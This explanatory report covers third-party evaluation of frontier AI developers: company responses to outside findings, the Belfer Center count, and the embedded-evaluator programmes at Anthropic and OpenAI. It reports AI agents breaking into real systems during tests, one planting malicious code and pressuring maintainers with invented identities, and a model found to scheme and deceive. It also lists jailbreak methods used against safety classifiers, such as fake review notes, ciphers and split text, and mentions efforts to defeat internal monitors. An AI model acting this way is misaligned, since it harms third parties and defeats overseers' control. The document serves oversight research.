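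METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR used the credits to run AI agents that did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but was not confident that it would have detected one. It also found that they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about.

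The original plan was for two days of work with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. In its early drafts, METR noted the gaps in this set, and OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much more complete one. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the episode also shows how much the findings of a short investigation can depend on what the company hands over first.

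OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although it had agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR also changed some structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that, while writing, it was aware a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident.

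OpenAI wrote a separate account of the incident and engaged the security company CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate its key findings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says METR and Redwood's work informed the company's analysis. METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

Anthropic also prepared transcripts for METR that summer, after finding that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on July 30. While assembling material for METR in August, it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

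## What companies did with outside findings, 2023 to 2026

METR's reviews led companies to change documents and measurements. Anthropic rewrote parts of its risk reports, for example, and OpenAI adopted about half of METR's recommendations on the gpt-oss experiments. It is harder to find out whether companies change their models and safeguards when an outsider finds something dangerous. Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on November 18, 2026.

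### How the study counted findings and responses

Casper and colleagues gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in these reports.

The researchers first kept only the adverse findings. A finding qualified if it was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks. This left 211 findings, of which 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

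Relying on the companies' frameworks makes the result harder to dismiss, because a company can't easily object that academics invented the danger. The requirement for an identifiable model excludes anonymized results, such as those UK AISI published in 2024 on four leading models, described in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). Nobody could link these results to a particular company's later fix.

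The researchers then looked for a company response to each significant finding. The response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and proportionate to the risk. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A general promise to keep improving safety would not count, nor would an evaluator's statement that the company had fixed the problem.

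| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 | — |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 | About 2.5 per report |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 18.8% of all findings |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 84.8% of adverse findings |
| Significant findings without a specific, proportionate and documented company response | 154 | 86.0% of significant findings |
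| Significant findings with such a response | 25 | 14.0% of significant findings |

Governments did not do much better than companies. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action. Britain's NCSC also issued nonbinding advice after the Zero Energy test, but too late to be included in the study. The policy and company rates are not directly comparable because the first is based on 211 findings and the second on 179.

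The 86% figure also pools all developers and evaluators, so it can't show which company responds best. Even a count for each company would need careful reading, because a developer that lets in many evaluators and allows them to publish will collect more adverse findings than one that admits none.

### Silence and inaction

A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found the problem. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on the share of the study's findings that companies did nothing about. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 154 they quietly fixed, but if it was half, they acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%.

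A company may have ordinary reasons to fix a problem without publicly describing the fix or crediting whoever reported the problem. A detailed description of a repaired safeguard may help someone attack a similar one. The company's own testers may have found the problem earlier, in which case it has no reason to credit anyone else. Its engineers may also retrain a filter on hundreds of attacks at once without recording who reported each one.

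Company documents are also too incomplete for a missing credit to an outside evaluator to mean much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that public reporting on outside assessments was inconsistent, even between documents from the same developer, and that system cards frequently mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 company release reports with 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and labour, and found the companies' reporting sparse and often superficial. Those subjects differ from the severe risks in the Belfer Center study, but companies probably omit information about both in much the same way.

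Other gaps could make the companies look better than they are. A company may credit a government partner for a change it would have made anyway, because doing so is good publicity. A documented fix may not work. Some of the worst findings may never be published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause, which lets a developer withdraw from a review, can reduce disclosure to a statement that the review took place. Because the researchers started from published reports, they may also have missed problems that evaluators reported privately and companies promptly fixed.

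Casper and colleagues found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. The numbers support that conclusion well, but not the claim that companies ignore 86% of dangerous findings.

Better records would help show what companies did with outside findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that a developer respond publicly to each assessment, listing the recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible for each, and by when, and then publish progress updates. The evaluator could recommend a deadline and later check the result. A company that had done nothing would then have to say so, lie about it, or publicly miss its own deadline.

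A repeat test is stronger evidence of a fix than a written reply. The evaluator would try the same attack on the released product, look for new attacks of the same type, and ideally test with the safeguard on and off to measure its effect. In March 2025, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that outsiders mostly tested models with safety measures already in place, which rules out that comparison.

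The best evidence of what companies did with past findings is probably in their internal records of when a report arrived and when somebody changed the code. Surveys can recover a little of this information. The survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) included six questions for companies about outside testing before release, but someone with access to the records would have to check the answers.

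### Fixes that companies have described

OpenAI and Anthropic published the most detailed accounts of fixes made in response to outside findings. Both accounts appeared on September 12, 2025, and described the companies' work with CAISI and UK AISI.

The quickest fix was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to it, and later attacked the released version and found two security flaws. These could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI reported the problems immediately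 and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

From May to August 2025, UK AISI looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It wanted to find universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the AI monitors used to detect misuse. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would find weaknesses, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and UK AISI would test them again.

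UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, including settings that had let harmful material through without triggering moderation. Others led it to fix its policy enforcement or train its filters further. OpenAI gave no times for these fixes and did not say whether it had fixed everything in the reports. It reported UK AISI's view that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned them.

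US CAISI and UK AISI both tested early versions of Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. They found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes five kinds of weakness.

| What the institutes found | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|
| False notes, such as a claim that a human had reviewed the exchange, could get past the filters | Patched the weaknesses |
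| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges to avoid detection | Restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness |
| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection |
| Harmful text could pass if split into harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
| An automated system turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

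The restructuring is the most substantial change in either account, because patching one jailbreak often leaves similar ones working. Anthropic did not say how long any of this work took.

Nearly all of this comes from the companies. On September 25 the American government published a short notice, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The notice partly confirms the companies' accounts, since CAISI knew what it had reported and could have objected to a false account, but it is not a separate check of whether the fixes worked.

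These problems were also the kind that companies find easiest to fix. An engineer can repeat a working attack, change the software and try the attack again. Neither company's account mentions a delayed or cancelled release. A finding that a model is deceptive or too capable is much harder to deal with, because the company may have to train the model further or not release it.

### Findings that were harder to resolve

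After testing an early version of Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research advised Anthropic in 2025 against deploying it. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic disclosed this advice in its safety report when it released Claude Opus 4 that May. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quoted Apollo's reason, that the early version "schemes and deceives at such high rates", and found it strange that Anthropic had not brought Apollo back to test the final version. The commenter also thought companies that admitted nothing were far worse.

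Anthropic (2025) included the company's own detailed alignment assessment in a system card for the first time, but no second assessment from Apollo, the evaluator that had given the original warning. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's damaging advice, though a repeat test by Apollo would have been much better evidence that the problem was gone.

In spring 2026, UK AISI tried to verify OpenAI's fix for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 but couldn't complete the check. Its testers had developed the jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that a configuration problem stopped the institute from verifying the final version.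 OpenAI said it introduced the model with its "strongest set of safeguards to date", but outsiders couldn't tell whether the updates had worked.

Companies' first responses to an incident can be even vaguer. On August 4, 2026, UK AISI reported on the incident in its own cyber tests, in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 separate violations, 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Chinese-language article by 吕 (2026), *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainers to accept it. One maintainer spotted the code and rejected it.

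OpenAI replied the same day that safeguards around models, including those in test environments, must improve as the models do. Anthropic said it was gathering details with the institute and reviewing Claude's reasoning. Neither company named a specific fix, which is understandable on the first day, and neither reply would have met the Belfer Center study's definition of a response.

By late September, after a series of incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported slowing reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) to improve safety, as Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. This slowdown may matter more than any number of patched filters. But it followed many events, some of which the companies had discovered themselves, so a study that requires explicit attribution could easily give outside evaluators no credit for the slowdown.

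The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes much further than the Belfer Center study, claiming that outside evaluation has never caused a model to be "blocked, postponed or constrained" before release. "Constrained" is too strong, since Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened safeguards before release because of what government testers found. The claim about blocking and postponing is harder to refute, because none of the fixes described here involved a delay that the company publicly attributed to an outside evaluator.

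### What other industries do differently

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that companies would respond more consistently if AI had similar formal mechanisms for giving evaluators access, responding to findings, fixing problems, verifying the fixes and following up. At present, an evaluator can report a problem to a company and never learn what the company did about it.

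For most of the 154 findings, the public can't tell whether the company refused to act or just didn't respond. American aviation has a simple remedy for this problem. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each one addressed to the department in writing within 90 days. The Secretary can refuse a recommendation, but the public can then see that it was refused.

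In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment. If membership is voluntary, AI companies could leave when they dislike a finding, whereas American brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to the authority.

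AI differs most from these industries in what an inspector can check. An auditor can check a bank's accounts against agreed rules. Cotra points out that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Even for an inspector with full legal powers, good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught the model to do well on those tests.

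Fixes are also less final in AI. A company that blocks one jailbreak may face a similar one within hours, whereas a mechanic who replaces a cracked part has dealt with that crack. Models change quickly too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than 90 days after it made GPT-5.6 generally available, so a deadline borrowed from aviation could expire after the model it covered had been replaced.

Drug regulators keep collecting reports of harm after they approve a drug. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a similar system for AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They argue that many risks depend on how people use a model and may appear only after release, which limits what earlier tests can catch. Such a system would add evidence from real use, but someone would still need to record what the company did about each report.

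None of these differences is a good reason for companies not to reply. A developer that disagrees with an evaluator about how to measure a danger can still write down whether it accepts a finding, what it has changed, and whether the evaluator has tested the change.

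## Evaluators working inside the companies since September 2026

An evaluator who can see a company's internal systems can find out whether anyone acted on a warning without a public reply. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. By December, Anthropic had given a METR team access of that kind, and OpenAI had agreed to narrower pilot projects with four organizations.

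### The September pledges

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026). One reason was how fast AI had advanced since roughly the summer, which he linked to AI's growing role in building the next generation of models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Amodei also warned that commercial competition could worsen the risks of cyberattacks, bioterrorism and losing control of AI.

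In the essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Nolan (2026) reported that day, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that they would have permanent access to the company's safety practices.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his own pledge on the same day. He said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). NPR traces the promise to the Hugging Face attack, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company in July, and the public alarm that followed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's pledge as a response to Amodei's. Altman told Fortune that AI companies needed to put egos and competition aside, and he hinted at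 a coordinated plan, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026).

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that other company heads supported the call. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, was one of them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, but a favourable response is much weaker than a promise to let evaluators in.

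Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. His objection also applies to embedding, because a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also decide what they see. Within a week of the pledges, an open letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for embedding evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

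### How embedding differs from earlier testing

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model shortly before release can miss harm during internal use, weaknesses in the company's own procedures, and bad behaviour that a model avoids when it recognises that it is being tested.

Anthropic defines embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and talk to staff. Anthropic expects them to check whether it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents.

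If a model sometimes disables the software that monitors it, an evaluator with ordinary API access could build a test for this behavior. An embedded evaluator could search the records of last month's real work for cases where it happened, find out who saw the alert, and ask what that person did next. These records are also better evidence than an artificial test if the model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

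Working in a company's office doesn't by itself give evaluators employee-level access. METR's team worked at OpenAI's offices when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, but had far less access than employees.

### Accenture, METR and SecureBio at Anthropic

Anthropic's first announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), came on September 18, six days after the essay. The company said it would work with Accenture, a large consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the partnership. The work includes evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment, and testing their safeguards.

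Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. That averages at least $200 million a year from each company, roughly twice UK AISI's annual budget. If they spend it, developers may be less able to blame short or shallow tests on a shortage of skilled evaluators.

Accenture is an unusual choice because it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic argues that this work gives Accenture useful knowledge of how organizations use AI. The work also gives Accenture a commercial reason, which METR and UK AISI don't have, to want its customers to trust AI models. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

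On October 15, Anthropic said it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of that information could help malicious people or commercial rivals. Anthropic's solution is to show evaluators the evidence and have them publish reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

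Anthropic provided the six-person METR team with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Comparing their access to that team's is more useful than calling it "employee-like", since an engineer or a salesperson may have no reason to see the evidence on risk.

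METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported. Anthropic had a veto over some of METR's earlier reviews but never used it. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic therefore can't stop METR from announcing a worrying conclusion, but it can remove much of the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

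SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator. Anthropic listed it alongside Accenture in the October announcement but described only METR's access as employee-like. SecureBio had previously tested OpenAI's models for biological risks before their release.

The company was also in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Tests will be hard to repeat if the important evidence exists only on one company's computers.

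### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

On November 5, METR published its first large study from inside Anthropic, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, so it began a month before Amodei's pledge and was nearly finished when Anthropic announced employee-like access. The study is therefore better evidence of what METR can do with deep access than of how the new arrangement works.

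METR spent eleven weeks on its study of Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, it had interviewed only one employee.

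METR got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could still decline individual requests. Brinsa reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. It therefore could not check the reported scores by running its own tests on those models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that someone can grade. Most of the team agreed with the conclusion, but not everyone did. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

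Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score designed by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It could include unreleased models because Anthropic supplied the dates on which they became available to most employees.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
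|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produces figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. This wider range therefore deserves more weight than the confidence interval.

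Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make a return to normal speed look like acceleration. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change seem more likely than a single jump.

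METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors, such as hiring, probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the most important factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading of that guess, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, compared with twice the old rate with it.

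Interviews helped explain how AI could have this effect. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments that would have taken a day or two to code, and now try many more. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish, or may run more experiments without learning much.

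METR found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early "signs of life". It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). NPR reported that the assessment increased concern about AI systems that build more powerful successors and led some people to call for laws against the practice.

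### Most of the key evidence stayed secret

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

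This is far better than silent deletion because readers know roughly what is missing, but they still can't judge whether the missing material supports METR's conclusion. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Another expert might have concluded from the same material that the company was moving 1.3 times as fast, or three times. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

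Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made it harder for outsiders to check the work, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. This is a serious argument, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the danger METR was studying. But Anthropic also has a financial interest in keeping its methods secret, and outsiders can't tell which redactions it could have justified on safety grounds alone.

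Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also narrowed the study midway. The company dropped METR's planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. There is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, but the figure would have been a good test of whether safety work was keeping up with capabilities, which was the point of Amodei's essay.

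METR also disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The second pressure was that criticizing redactions could affect METR's future access to companies. METR took no payment for the study but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

### What METR saw in the private risk report

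METR published a shorter companion piece on the same day, reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. The review shows how much difference access to a private document can make.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Most readers would conclude that the speedup was safely below 2, but they couldn't tell whether the actual estimate was 1.3 or 1.9.

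Brinsa says the private version differed, with Anthropic's central estimate at just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR also calculated from other figures in it that one of the company's main indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times.

| Question | Public version | Private version and METR's calculation |
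|---|---|---|
| Had research reached twice its earlier speed? | Not yet | Probably not, but plausibly yes |
| How close was it? | "Significantly faster" | Central estimate just under 2; one indicator at 1.97 |
| How sure was Anthropic? | Stated without this doubt | Thought its estimate more likely too high than too low |

The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate but misleading, because 1.97 is only 1.5% below two and nobody can measure research speed that precisely. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

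The difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling of research speed as a warning sign. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported no sustained doubling due to AI. Both statements may be right, since they cover different models and are worded differently, but readers of the card would have benefited from knowing how close the July estimate was to a doubling.

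An evaluator with only the public report could have complained that it gave no figure, but could not have found the sentence Anthropic left out. Anthropic's redaction rights did little harm on this point, since readers can now compare the two versions. But readers had to wait until November 5, almost twelve weeks after the public report and nearly four months after the date of the models it covered, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

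### OpenAI's first phase

On November 16, OpenAI announced pilot projects with four organizations it calls "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the assessors will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

OpenAI gives each assessor the access it thinks the project needs. This can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and discussions with researchers and engineers. The company's protocols also cover conflicts of interest, disputes, and when assessors may publish.

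**Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. They will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
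4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

This order makes sense because good test results mean less if training has taught a model to hide what it is doing. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, and behaviour that its monitors have flagged. Apollo can also talk to researchers and run its own tests.

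Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo calls these rights "meta-transparency".

The rule on information from employees is stricter. OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to talk to the assessors. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. Apollo also can't publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

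Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's records or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. Requiring confirmation protects readers from rumours and makes the company responsible for its answers. The rule about approaching Apollo is harder to defend, because an employee who has seen something wrong may keep quiet if management will hear about the conversation first.

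**METR** has a project on alignment and a preliminary agreement for one on monitoring. In the alignment project, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records. According to the OpenAI text that Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access. This gives it more freedom than it had in the Hugging Face investigation, but it can still only find problems in the single training run that OpenAI chose.

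The second project would follow up on an exercise earlier in 2026. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. Testing the monitors again would be a chance to check the patches.

**Transluce** has the shortest stated project, six weeks starting in early December. It will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will work on site and see raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They will also get selected test methods, many transcripts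 from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

OpenAI approves the individual Transluce employees and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

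Transluce controls its own report, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. If it finds that such a model deceives its users, the public won't learn about it from the report. The committee will receive the unredacted findings, so someone outside management can at least press the company to act.

**Goodfire** researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs. Unlike the others, they will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who can use the findings to improve safety, and will publish some of what they learn. As of January, no outside evaluator was known to have piloted white-box access to a closed model, so this may be a technical advance.

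Goodfire's work is less clearly an independent evaluation. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. A specialist who helps engineers fix a training run may do more for safety than a critic who writes a public report, but the public learns less if most of the findings go to the company.

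### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Several AI safety researchers told NPR the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders by pointing out what they have missed.

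Transluce, one of the assessors, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors because nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but he concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI said the programme fulfilled its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

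In its defence, OpenAI says embedded evaluation has no standards yet. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and ask OpenAI for a statement about something they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

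Small projects are a reasonable way to start, because a fixed question and a deadline make it easier to judge whether an assessor succeeded, and limited access reduces the harm if somebody leaks a secret. Transluce has agreed with OpenAI to follow its pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access. The details are not final, but the agreement supports OpenAI's claim that the pilots are a first step.

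The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic said in September that no standards existed and a month later gave METR access close to that of its own risk-assessment team. Altman's phrase was vague, since employees of a large company differ in what they can see, but nearly all of them can talk to their colleagues without a list of approved names. OpenAI has therefore not yet given its assessors employee-like access in any ordinary sense.

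### The two companies compared

The first column of the table follows the seven questions from the beginning of this reference. For Anthropic, the table combines METR's new access with METR's study from August to October, when the terms were different.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it admit? | METR, Accenture and SecureBio; early talks with others, including Hugging Face | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
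| When does the work start? | Employee-like access for METR had begun by October 15 | Announced November 16; Transluce starts in early December |
| How long does it last? | Amodei promised permanent access; METR's study took eleven weeks | Apollo: four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Which models? | METR's study used scores from unreleased models, without running them | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones |
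| What non-public information? | For METR, nearly the same tools and systems as the company's risk-assessment team | Varies by project; internal tests, training records and monitoring data |
| Who pays? | METR took no payment for its study but used free tokens; Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
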